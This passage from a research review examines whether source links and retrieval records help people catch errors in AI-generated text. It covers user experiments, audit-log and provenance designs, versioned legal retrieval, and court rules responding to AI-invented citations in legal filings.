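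Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves. They agreed with Theta this often:

| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
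| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources by themselves led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, as the helpful sources did in the invented example. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds, as the merely convincing sources did.

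Even with sources, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions because most people get them wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Overall, participants were correct about 45% of the time with the answer only and 53% with sources, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, an AI that was right 80% of the time would lead to correct decisions in 65% of cases with sources alone and 69% with sources and explanations. Sources alone would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally. A lawyer who worries most about accepting false statements might prefer sources alone, which produced the lowest over-reliance.

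The experiment also shows that ratings can be misleading. When sources accompanied a wrong answer without an explanation, participants rated the answer as better justified (3.90 out of 7, compared with 2.81 without sources). They were also more confident in their own final answers, but they agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often. Researchers who had collected only ratings might have concluded that sources make people more gullible.

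Opening the sources seemed to help. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none and 19.5% for those without links. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and those who opened one may have been more careful to begin with.

People who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to whole web pages, such as the CIA World Factbook's entry on Brazil, so participants had to find the relevant fact and sometimes do a calculation. A link to the exact passage might have worked better, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

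This is the best evidence that sources can improve reliance, but it comes from favorable conditions. The links were real and relevant, their content was mostly accurate, and the questions had definite answers that a reader could look up. The tenant sentence would be harder to check because Source B appears to agree with it. The participants were also not lawyers or scholars doing their own work, so the ten-point drop in over-reliance is a poor estimate of how much sources would reduce over-reliance in a legal research tool.

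### Less trust, but the same amount of editing

PaperTrail, the tool that marks unsupported and missing claims in an answer, had a different effect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it with 26 NASA researchers. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against a skeptical reviewer. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers while editing.

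Participants could check the chatbot's answers with PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they had a simpler display that let them click a sentence in an answer to see the source passage. Both tools showed sources, so the experiment cannot show how either compares with having no sources.

| Average | Simpler display | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
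| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability of the display | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of the draft. The researchers measured reliance by how little participants changed:

reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

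A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. This measure, based on edit distance, has the advantage of recording what people did instead of what they said. But it counts all word changes equally, so fixing an error can score the same as rewording a correct sentence.

Adding "only where the landlord already knew of the defect" to the tenant sentence in a 300-word draft would fix a serious legal error but still leave the score at about 0.98. The software also ignores very common words, except negations such as "not", so adding just the word "only" would probably not affect the score.

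Nobody graded the edited drafts, so the PaperTrail group may have made better edits without making more of them. Some participants may also have left text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them about problems. PaperTrail marked the chatbot's answers, not the draft, so participants who saw that an answer had left out an important claim still had to work out whether the draft had the same fault.

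Participants had little time. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the four papers ran to between 11 and 16 pages each, excluding references and appendices. Several participants complained that the system was slow, and others found the display cluttered on a laptop screen. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A professional with a deadline might well do the same, although someone who used PaperTrail daily would learn to work faster with it.

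The sample was too small to rule out a modest change in reliance. It also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the tools, so the results describe the more engaged participants.

### Highlights and summaries for law students

Only one of these experiments used legal documents, and it tested a different kind of help. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 students from nine US law schools in early 2022. The students read three legal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), answered questions about the facts and the legal claims, and judged whether the plaintiff should win.

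One group of students received a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint. A second group saw the complaint with words highlighted in blue, with darker shades for words that counted more when the model wrote its summary. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

Students with the highlights finished in about 16 minutes on average, 29.7% less than the 22 minutes taken by students without AI help. All four groups were similarly accurate, averaging between 85% and 88%, and neither kind of help changed how the students judged the plaintiff's case. The summaries alone saved no time. Students with both kinds of help appeared to be slower than students with highlights alone, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

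The highlights are only loosely similar to source links, because they mark words in a document by their weight in the model's calculation and do not connect a generated statement to its evidence. Nielsen and colleagues could not establish why the highlights saved time. The students also always had the full complaint in front of them, as a lawyer who follows links to the original document would.

This experiment can't show whether highlights affect over-reliance, because students had no bad summaries to reject. The researchers used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI summary good enough to publish, which was true of 58 of the 100 they considered. Two of the four researchers worked at Thomson Reuters, which supplied the AI model, though the company's agreement with the university provided for full academic freedom.

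In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, the task was closer to checking AI text against its source. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints for correctness and writing quality. Highlights based on the model's weights cut the time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. Marking the words that the complaint shared with the summary seems more like a source link, but it did not save time. The study had only two reviewers and did not measure how many errors they missed, so its results are suggestive at best.

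### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues tested whether people trusted an answer more with citations than without. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether people trusted a language model less after using PaperTrail, a display that pointed out the model's omissions. A good display might lower trust in the model while raising trust in the display itself, and the PaperTrail researchers acknowledge that participants may not have separated the two. If a good display does lower trust in the model, a vendor trying to maximize that trust could reject the displays that best expose errors.

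The quality of the sources also matters. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants could open a link and find that Theta was wrong, and 45 wrote that they had changed their answer when the sources contradicted it. A random link cannot reveal such errors. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless sources might even increase over-reliance by making an answer look more trustworthy. Many misgrounded legal citations are more deceptive than a random link because the case is real and on the right subject.

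Participants in these experiments also had much less reason to check what they read than a lawyer who may face sanctions for a false citation. In the trust experiments, they only had to give a rating, and nothing depended on whether the answer was true. Theta's users had to commit to an answer, but they earned a flat fee. The NASA researchers were unpaid and worked with unfamiliar papers. One of them did not believe all of the AI's output but thought it was "close enough to complete the task at hand".

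The studies also required different amounts of work. Participants who opened Theta's sources spent about two minutes on a question, while those who had sources but didn't open them spent one minute. Verifying a draft about four technical papers takes much longer. We therefore can't conclude from PaperTrail that detailed source displays don't affect behavior, or from Theta that ordinary links are enough.

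### Do sources help by making checking cheaper?

Research on AI-assisted decisions offers an explanation for most of these results. People check an AI's output when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort, so extra information helps mainly if it makes checking easier. Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret their own result this way, suggesting that checking took too much mental effort for what participants stood to gain.

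A simple version of the argument is that a reader checks a statement if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is how likely the reader thinks an error is, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal it, and *L* is the loss if it goes unnoticed.

Suppose a lawyer thinks a statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, that checking would reveal 80% of errors, and that an unnoticed error would add an hour of work later. Checking is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If finding the passage takes four minutes, the lawyer won't bother. A link that reduces this to one minute makes checking worthwhile.

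But the link can also make the statement look more reliable. If the lawyer now thinks the chance of an error is only 1%, checking is worth less than 30 seconds of the lawyer's time, so the lawyer skips it even though it now takes a quarter as long. Sources can therefore make people either more or less likely to check. In the trust experiments, where few people checked or nobody could, the sources probably affected people mainly by reassuring them. Theta's users had sources that could settle the question, and enough of them used those sources to reduce over-reliance.

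The argument also explains why Theta's explanations did not keep people from accepting wrong answers. A fluent paragraph makes an answer seem more likely to be right but gives the reader no quick way to check the facts in it. Readers could, however, spot an explanation that contradicted itself without opening anything. Theta's explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

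The phrase links in Traceable Text fit the argument as well, because they helped readers of medical summaries find errors in less time.

Other evidence is less favorable. With SymGen's hover links, people checked game summaries faster but found no more of the planted errors. The law students with highlights also finished sooner without becoming more accurate, though their accuracy was already high. When checking is faster, people can check more or finish earlier, and these participants apparently chose to finish earlier. A law firm that bought such a tool to save time might see the same result.

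Making sources easier to reach may not lead people to read more of them either. In the experiment with four layouts, hover cards put source details closest to the text, but people using them opened the fewest sources. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users of AI, the average response to the statement that fact-checking AI takes too much time was 2.92 on a five-point scale, almost neutral. People may underestimate how much effort influences them, but this result does not suggest that effort is the only obstacle.

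Some of this evidence no longer looks contradictory if checking a source takes more effort than just opening it. The reader also has to find the relevant words, understand them and notice any difference from the generated text. Links to whole web pages only make it easier to open the source. This may be why so many people opened Theta's sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

In the tenant example, a link to the judgment would only save the lawyer from having to search for it. A phrase-level link would also make it easier to compare the text with the judgment and would raise *d*, the chance that a quick check reveals the error.

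## What must be recorded so that someone else can check the retrieval?

A phrase-level link helps someone reading the draft, but an opposing lawyer, a judge's clerk or a journal reviewer may also want to know whether the search behind the draft was any good. A list of citations isn't enough to judge this, because it omits what the system searched, what it found but the draft didn't cite, and which version of each document the model received. If a memo cites the statute (A) and the judgment (B), the citations don't show whether the system also found a judgment that went the other way, or had no recent judgments to search.

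In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a record that would let another person audit retrieval in BLAZE, a system that runs research projects with AI agents and a collection of 158,338 papers, nearly all from AI conferences. Each search returns an "evidence snapshot" containing the query, any rewritten query, the IDs and scores of the papers and passages found, and details of their sources. The researchers say a system in regular use should also save the index version, the time, who or what ran the search, what the results were for, and which evidence was selected or ignored.

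The paper's list does not mention the wording of the passages, the final prompt or the model's settings, all of which a checker would need. The paper also doesn't test whether such records help anyone find an error.

### A record for the tenant sentence

Suppose that a lawyer asked about late notice on November 3, 2026, and that an amending act had raised the deadline from 30 days to 60 on July 1. All the entries are invented:

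| Field | Entry | What a checker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Can a tenant still claim after reporting a defect late?" | Whether the lawyer asked the right thing |
| Rewritten query | "late notice defect tenant excused" | Whether the system changed the question |
| Collection and index | State housing law, index of October 15, 2026 | What the search could have found |
| Time | November 3, 2026, 10:42 | Which documents are too recent to have been found |
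| Filters and limits | This state only; keep four passages, send three to the model | What the system excluded, and by what rule |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, instructions and randomness setting | What else could have changed the answer |
| Answer | "A tenant must give written notice within 30 days, and a court may excuse late notice." | Whether anyone edited the text afterward |

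The record also needs an entry for each passage:

| Rank and score | Source and version | Text | In the prompt? | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.84) | Statute A, section 12, as first enacted | "The tenant shall give written notice within 30 days of discovering the defect." | Yes | Yes |
| 2 (0.81) | Judgment B, paragraph 14 | "Late notice may be excused only where the landlord already knew of the defect." | Yes | Yes |
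| 3 (0.72) | Another judgment, paragraph 6 | "What the landlord's agent knows, the landlord knows." | Yes | No |
| 4 (0.58) | Amending act, section 3 | "In section 12, for '30 days' substitute '60 days' from July 1, 2026." | No | No |

The record shows two errors with different causes. The search found the amendment, but the three-passage limit kept it out of the prompt, so the model accurately repeated the old deadline it was given. The model received B's whole sentence but left out the condition. A better search would fix the deadline but not the missing condition. The citations, "A, B", would be the same if neither error had occurred.

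The text column is needed because a passage ID is useful only while the index exists. BLAZE deletes a document's passages and index entries on request, after which a snapshot containing only IDs could not be used to recover the text. If an agentic system searches several times, the record needs a set of entries for each search, including searches that found nothing. Even a complete record can't show whether the uncited judgment influenced the answer. Testing that requires removing the judgment from the retrieved material and checking whether the answer changes.

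### Standards from other fields

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years in systematic reviews. These reviews try to find every study on a question, so their conclusions depend on the quality of the search. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) is a 16-item checklist for reporting these searches. According to the checklist, authors should name each database and its platform, paste in every search "exactly as run", justify any limits, date each search and give the number of records from each source.

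PRISMA-S requires a reason for each limit, which BLAZE's design does not. The tenant record gives no reason for limiting the model to three passages. But PRISMA-S doesn't require the rank or score of each result. Systematic reviewers normally screen everything their searches return, and under the main PRISMA guidelines they report how many studies they excluded and why. A RAG system excludes passages because their scores are too low, so only the scores can show a checker why a passage was excluded.

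A checklist does not guarantee good records. Rethlefsen and colleagues report that compliance with PRISMA's earlier rules on searches was low. Even among reviews with librarian co-authors, only 64% had reproducible searches. Software that saves the fields automatically should produce better records than authors who write them up afterward.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for connecting the fields. Its three basic types are entities (such as a passage or a draft), activities (such as a search) and agents (people or software with some responsibility for an activity). In the tenant example, the search used the index and generated a list of passages. The model, acting on behalf of the lawyer, then used three of them to generate the sentence. The lawyer keeps some responsibility for the result.

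PROV also distinguishes *used* from *derived from*. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from that paint. The uncited judgment in the tenant record may be like that paint. The standard leaves it to others to determine when one thing derives from another, so logging every passage in the prompt as a source of the answer would assert more than anyone had established.

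PRISMA-S lists what to report about a search, BLAZE's snapshot adds the individual results, and PROV connects them to the finished text.

### The right words from the wrong year

The 30-day deadline in the tenant record would pass most citation checks, because the cited text does support it and is merely out of date. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that such errors come from the way legal retrieval works and that a better language model won't remove them. The paper describes three limitations, mostly with examples from Brazil's constitution:

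- **Structure.** A search for tax exemptions may return the words "religious entities and temples of any cult". The ban on taxing them is in the clauses above, so the fragment alone has no legal effect.
- **Time.** Asked whether there was a constitutional right to housing in 1999, a system may quote today's text, which includes one. The right was added in 2000.
- **Institutional cause.** The text on the presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988. But court decisions in 1991, 2009, 2016 and 2019 went back and forth on whether a defendant could be imprisoned before the last appeal. A system that returns only the text leaves out the decisions that determine what it currently means.

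Search by meaning is poorly suited to choosing between versions of a provision, because successive versions share most of their words and get similar vectors. Storing a full copy of the law after every amendment repeats the unchanged provisions, which can fill the top results with duplicates. Amending acts usually state only the change, so the amendment in the tenant record, which mentions neither tenants nor defects, could plausibly rank last.

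A system that stores every version of a rule must still use the right date to choose among them. de Martim distinguishes when a rule has legal effect from when it entered the official record. Suppose the legislature published the 60-day rule on March 1 and it took effect on July 1. A tenant discovered a defect on June 10 and gave notice on August 1, 52 days later. The notice was late under the old rule but on time under the new one, so the outcome depends on whether the new rule covers defects discovered before July. A record that says only "retrieved November 3, 2026" would not help settle this. It should also include the publication date, the date the text took effect and the dates of the events in the case.

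de Martim proposes linking each version of a provision to the act that created it and the act that ended it, so that software can look up the text for a given date instead of estimating it from similarity. Where an older rule may have lapsed without an explicit repeal, the system should leave the question to a lawyer. The paper is a theoretical survey and doesn't measure how often current tools fail. But it suggests a test that any lawyer can run: pick a provision that has changed, and ask the tool for the text on the day before the change and for the act that changed it.

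### A working system with versions

AI-Voyager, a public tool for reading laws, bills and policies about AI, already records much of this. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,318 documents in 3,653 versions, split into 812,537 passages. For each passage, the tool records the document version, a digital fingerprint of the source file, the pages, the blocks of text on the page, the exact character positions, and the passage's place in the sequence. For example, a citation about user consent in a North Carolina chatbot bill leads to block 104 on page 2 of the bill as introduced. When a list continues into a new passage, the tool repeats the list's opening words so that each item stays with the clause that governs it.

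Each index has a separate file that identifies the source files, the version of the splitting software and the model configuration. The system also logs its queries, the evidence it selected, its decisions about whether that evidence supports each statement, and the models it ran. These logs cover most of the fields in the tenant record.

AI-Voyager is better at telling editions apart than at answering questions about past law. State bills have 2.3 versions on average, but these are drafts from stages on the way to becoming law, not the text in force on a given date. The 29 national laws and 26 city policies have one version each, so the system has no earlier text of them to retrieve.

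On 360 test questions, the system's top 15 passages included an average of 83.0% of the relevant ones, compared with 80.5% for the best ordinary search. A language model wrote the questions, and each bill was represented by a single edition, the final one if available. The result is therefore little evidence that the system can find a provision's earlier wording.

Gaikwad and colleagues also watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 use AI-Voyager to study two bills. The participants could open the passage behind any answer, but they mostly took the citations as a sign of reliability and rarely checked them. One described citations as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", but admitted they hadn't checked any.

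### Replay, inspection and proof

People may want a retrieval record so they can rerun the search, see what it found at the time, or be sure that nobody has altered the record since.

Search results are easy to reproduce under laboratory conditions. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports identical results across five runs on each of several kinds of index, with the documents' vectors held fixed. Online services are less stable. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeated queries back to back on Reddit's AI search and usually got either the same sources or a substantially different set. The median overlap was 0.60, equivalent to two lists of eight sources with six in common. In large communities, when the sources were the same, the answer was nearly identical 89.6% of the time, so most of the variation came from the search.

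A lawyer who uses a commercial tool can't freeze its index, so someone else can repeat the search only if the vendor keeps old versions. BLAZE keeps old versions of its collection by freezing periodic releases.

A stored snapshot that includes the text can be checked without the old index or model. However, it doesn't show what the search missed. If the amending act had ranked 40th, a record of the top four passages would have contained no sign of it. To find the act, the checker would have to run a new search that was better than the original.

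Developers use hashes to show that nobody has altered a record. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a free software library in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing, deleting or inserting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The library detected all 2,000 alterations in a test, which the design more or less guarantees. It took about 22 millionths of a second to save each entry.

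Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the chain's storage can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the keeper can also cut off the end of a log undetected, because what remains is still a valid chain. The remedy for both is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. This matters most in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that relying on a log's operator fails when the operator is one of the parties, as a law firm would be if accused of filing false citations.

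| What happens | Replaying the search | Inspecting the snapshot | Proving it is unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Works, unless the model also rewrites queries; the answer may differ | Works | Works |
| The vendor rebuilds the index or adds documents | May fail without a copy of the old index | Works if the snapshot includes the text | Works |
| The vendor deletes a source | Fails if the search had found that source | Works if the snapshot includes the text | Works |
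| The keeper rewrites the log and its hashes | Works only if the query and settings are still correct | Misleads the reader | Fails without a hash held elsewhere |

A hash chain can also be intact when the record it covers is false. If the software saved the wrong prompt, the hashes would prove only that the saved prompt had not been changed since.

### Records of the drafting

A retrieval record ends with the model's answer, so it doesn't show how the text was edited afterward. Suppose the answer included B's condition but the filed memo did not. Comparing the two would show that the condition was removed, but not whether the lawyer cut it or a model did when later asked to "make this shorter."

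*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool for recording this stage. HaLLMark is a text editor connected to GPT-4 that saves each prompt and response. Text pasted from the AI turns orange, and the writer can mark other text as influenced by the AI. A timeline links the prompts to the text.

Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat window and editor. AI-written text made up an average of 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others, although the writers used about as many prompts with each. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the AI contributed less, because text stopped counting as AI-written once the writer reworded it. One participant said the highlighting "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

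Writers could also edit HaLLMark's history, because Hoque and colleagues meant it for self-monitoring and feared that publishers might use it for surveillance. A history that the writer can edit would be weak evidence in a dispute, but preventing edits would bring it closer to the surveillance they feared.

Later tools are more detailed and more secure. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) links each request to the passages it changed, because a label of "human" or "AI" can't show that a model first proofread a paragraph and later rewrote it. It also cites evidence that people misremember which text came from AI, especially when they have mixed it with their own, so asking the lawyer afterward is a poor substitute for a record.

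*Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that logs typing, pasting and AI assistance, replays the session and issues a digitally signed certificate. According to the paper's comparison, Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly Authorship also log AI assistance and offer replay, but neither digitally signs its reports. In a survey of 30 writers and 30 people who checked certificates, the checkers rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness 4.36 out of 5 on average. The writers answered different questions and gave an average rating of 3.73, and some were uneasy about being recorded in such detail.

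*Who Wrote This?* (2026) warns that a valid signature does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete. For example, a writer could retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, and the log would show a person typing.

Scholars can keep such records without special software. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) was written with help from Claude models, and its appendix describes the process. The project's records separate the source conversations, the development of the prompts and the later changes. For a legal draft, linking the drafting record to the retrieval record would let a checker follow the missing condition from B's text to the prompt, the model's answer and the final edit.

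### Costs and risks

A complete record would contain some of a law firm's most sensitive material, including client documents and the lawyer's questions about them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves confidentiality out of its prototype and notes that sensitive logs would need encryption and access controls. Nakrani's library can store a document's hash instead of its text. The hash would later prove that a particular file was the one used, but the checker would still have to get that file. If the publisher has since corrected a comma, the hash won't match, and the checker can't tell from it that the difference is trivial. Anyone who has the same document can also use the hash to confirm that the firm used it.

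Privilege is a harder problem, because a lawyer's queries can reveal which parts of a case the lawyer considered weak. US law generally protects such material from disclosure to the other side, but a firm that hands over part of a log to defend its research might then have to argue that the rest is still protected.

A retrieval log could also hurt the firm that keeps it. US lawyers generally have to tell the court about controlling authority that directly contradicts their position. If the log showed such a judgment ranked third in the results but not cited, the opponent would have good evidence that the lawyer's tool had found it. This risk is a strong argument for requiring logs, but it also gives firms a reason to record as little as possible.

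Licenses for commercial databases may limit how much text a subscriber can store. A firm could keep the full text of the cited passages and only the IDs, versions and hashes of the rest. The record would then lack the text of uncited passages, such as the amending act in the tenant example, where it is most useful. A checker with a subscription could still look up those passages if the publisher kept the old versions.

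Storage is a much smaller problem. If each query finds 50 passages of two kilobytes, its record takes up about 100 kilobytes. A firm with 500 lawyers who each ran 20 queries on 250 working days would fill 250 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. A copy of the index can also be small enough to store. AI-Voyager's vectors would take up about five gigabytes at four bytes per number, though a national legal database would need far more. Firms usually can't replay old searches because the vendor, not the firm, has the index.

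The last risk is that nobody reads the logs. People who don't open a citation are unlikely to study a list of 50 passages, so firms would need software to review the logs first. It could flag a citation to a passage that was never in the prompt, or a provision that had changed before the date of the search. Checking for changed provisions would have caught the 30-day deadline, if the collection linked the amending act to the statute. Neither check would have caught the missing condition, because the right version of B was in the prompt and the citation pointed to it, so somebody would still have to compare the sentence with B.

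## What do courts and journals require, and would mandatory links help?

Courts and journals already hold lawyers and scholars responsible for the citations in work they sign. Many courts and journals have added rules about AI since ChatGPT appeared, and some lawyers now want courts to require a working link for every authority a filing cites.

### How many invented citations reach the courts?

The best-known count comes from AI Hallucination Cases, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 by then in the fourth. More than half of the cases therefore date from 2026, although the number has fallen each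 quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI, and a few with unconfirmed allegations of AI use. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention. It also overrepresents the United States, where court records are easier to search. In October 2026, the software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases out of 2,184. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

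A list of decisions can't show what share of citations are bad. Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure this share using millions of US filings from 2015 to 2025. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports that about 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, and that invalid citations did not spike. A few hundred invented cases would hardly change the rate if a million citations already contained 60,000 human mistakes, so the steady rate doesn't show that AI invents few cases. The researchers stress how hard it is to tell AI inventions from human mistakes at scale.

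In *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority cited an Illinois Supreme Court decision, *Mack v. Anderson*, that ChatGPT had made up. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed. The lawyer who signed the brief admitted that he had not checked every citation, according to Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025), and the bill came to about $59,000.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case decided in November 2026, in which a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief. The brief cited real authorities, but the other side pointed out that it contained fabricated quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court ordered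 him to pay $2,500 himself.

### What the signature already promises

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Citing an invented case can violate this rule whether or not the signer used AI.

In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court adopted a more explicit rule. Ambrogi (2026) reports that under amended rule 2.515, anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves, and courts can respond to violations with anything from a reprimand to dismissal. The court mainly wanted one statewide rule to replace the various orders lower courts had issued. A day later, a federal judge in Florida asked the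 committee responsible for Rule 11 to consider similar wording (Barksdale, 2026, *Rules Suggestion*).

"Accurately cited" could mean that the name and page number are right, or that the filing describes the authority correctly. *Leiske* would be a clear violation on the second reading but perhaps not on the first.

The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit went further on quotations. In February 2026, it sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited seven cases that ChatGPT invented and misattributed statements to real cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. In November, it posted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation. Henderson (2026) calls the rule unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

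The Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, has a comparable rule. Under a practice note in force since February 2025, authors who used generative AI for written submissions must verify that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings. They may not rely on an AI tool alone for that check. Checking relevance comes closer than anything in Florida's wording to checking that a source supports the sentence citing it, though a relevant source may still not support that sentence.

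| Rule or proposal | What the filer must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law | In force |
| Florida rule 2.515 | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Certify that a person verified authorities and quotations | Posted; sanctions from the start of 2027 |
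| New South Wales practice note | Verify that authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant, if AI was used | In force since February 2025 |
| Eastern Missouri rule 2.16 | Nothing extra; links are optional | In force since 2005 |
| Hyperlink rule | Add a working link to every authority | Proposal |
| Citation authentication | File a copy of every cited case | Proposal |

Other courts ask whether the filer used AI at all. The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* from one federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires a statement about AI with every filing, even if nobody used it. If somebody did, the filer must also certify that a person reviewed the AI-drafted language and that the citations are real. Connecticut's judges require filers to verify AI-generated citations independently, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of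 AI Output In Filings*.

A New York court advisory committee rejected both AI bans and disclosure requirements in January 2026. It preferred to rely on the promise attorneys already make implicitly when they sign a filing, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports.

### A link or a copy for every authority

Oliver Roberts, who teaches at Washington University's law school, thinks another certification would change lawyers' paperwork but not how they work. In National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), he proposes a "Hyperlink Rule", whose model text would require "a functional hyperlink for each citation" to a court decision, statute or other legal authority. The link must work on the day of filing and lead to an official government source or a reputable research database that the court can reasonably access.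 The lawyer must still write out the full citation and remains responsible for describing the authority fairly.

Roberts expects the benefit of mandatory links to come before filing, because a lawyer who tries to link *Mack v. Anderson* will search for the case, find nothing and remove the citation. Judges and their clerks would also save the time they now spend looking up each citation.

Courts have long allowed such links. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Hyperlinks in Electronically Filed Documents* (2005) permits a link to a cited source, but the link may not replace the standard citation, and neither the link nor the linked site is part of the court record. Roberts's model text has the same two limits, so its main change is to make the link compulsory. He also cites a 2020 order for New York's Commercial Division that lets judges require links to legal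 authorities and encourages lawyers to add them even when judges don't require them.

In National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Ryan Walter instead proposes that lawyers file an "authentication folder" containing a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing software would check the folder against the citations and reject the filing if any case was missing. Federal appeals courts already require copies of some unpublished decisions, and Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* suggests extending that requirement to trial courts.

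A chatbot can write the text of a case it invents, which contradicts Walter's claim that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, and they filed fake opinions that ChatGPT had generated. Software that checked only whether each citation had a matching file would have accepted them.

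To catch a forged copy, the court would have to compare it with an independent collection, which might make the copy unnecessary. Hicks describes a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. A court could run a similar check on every filing, but it should treat a flag only as a reason to look further, since the collection has gaps.

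### Has any court adopted the link rule?

No court appears to have adopted the Hyperlink Rule by early December 2026. The claim that Illinois would be first comes from an article quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal Cases*. According to Taft's *Illinois Supreme Court Provides Guidance on AI Use in Legal Proceedings*, the Illinois policy instead applies the existing rules of professional conduct, under which lawyers must make sure their authorities are real and still good law. Walter adds that this guidance discourages judges from requiring disclosure of AI use but doesn't bind them, and several Illinois judges require disclosure.

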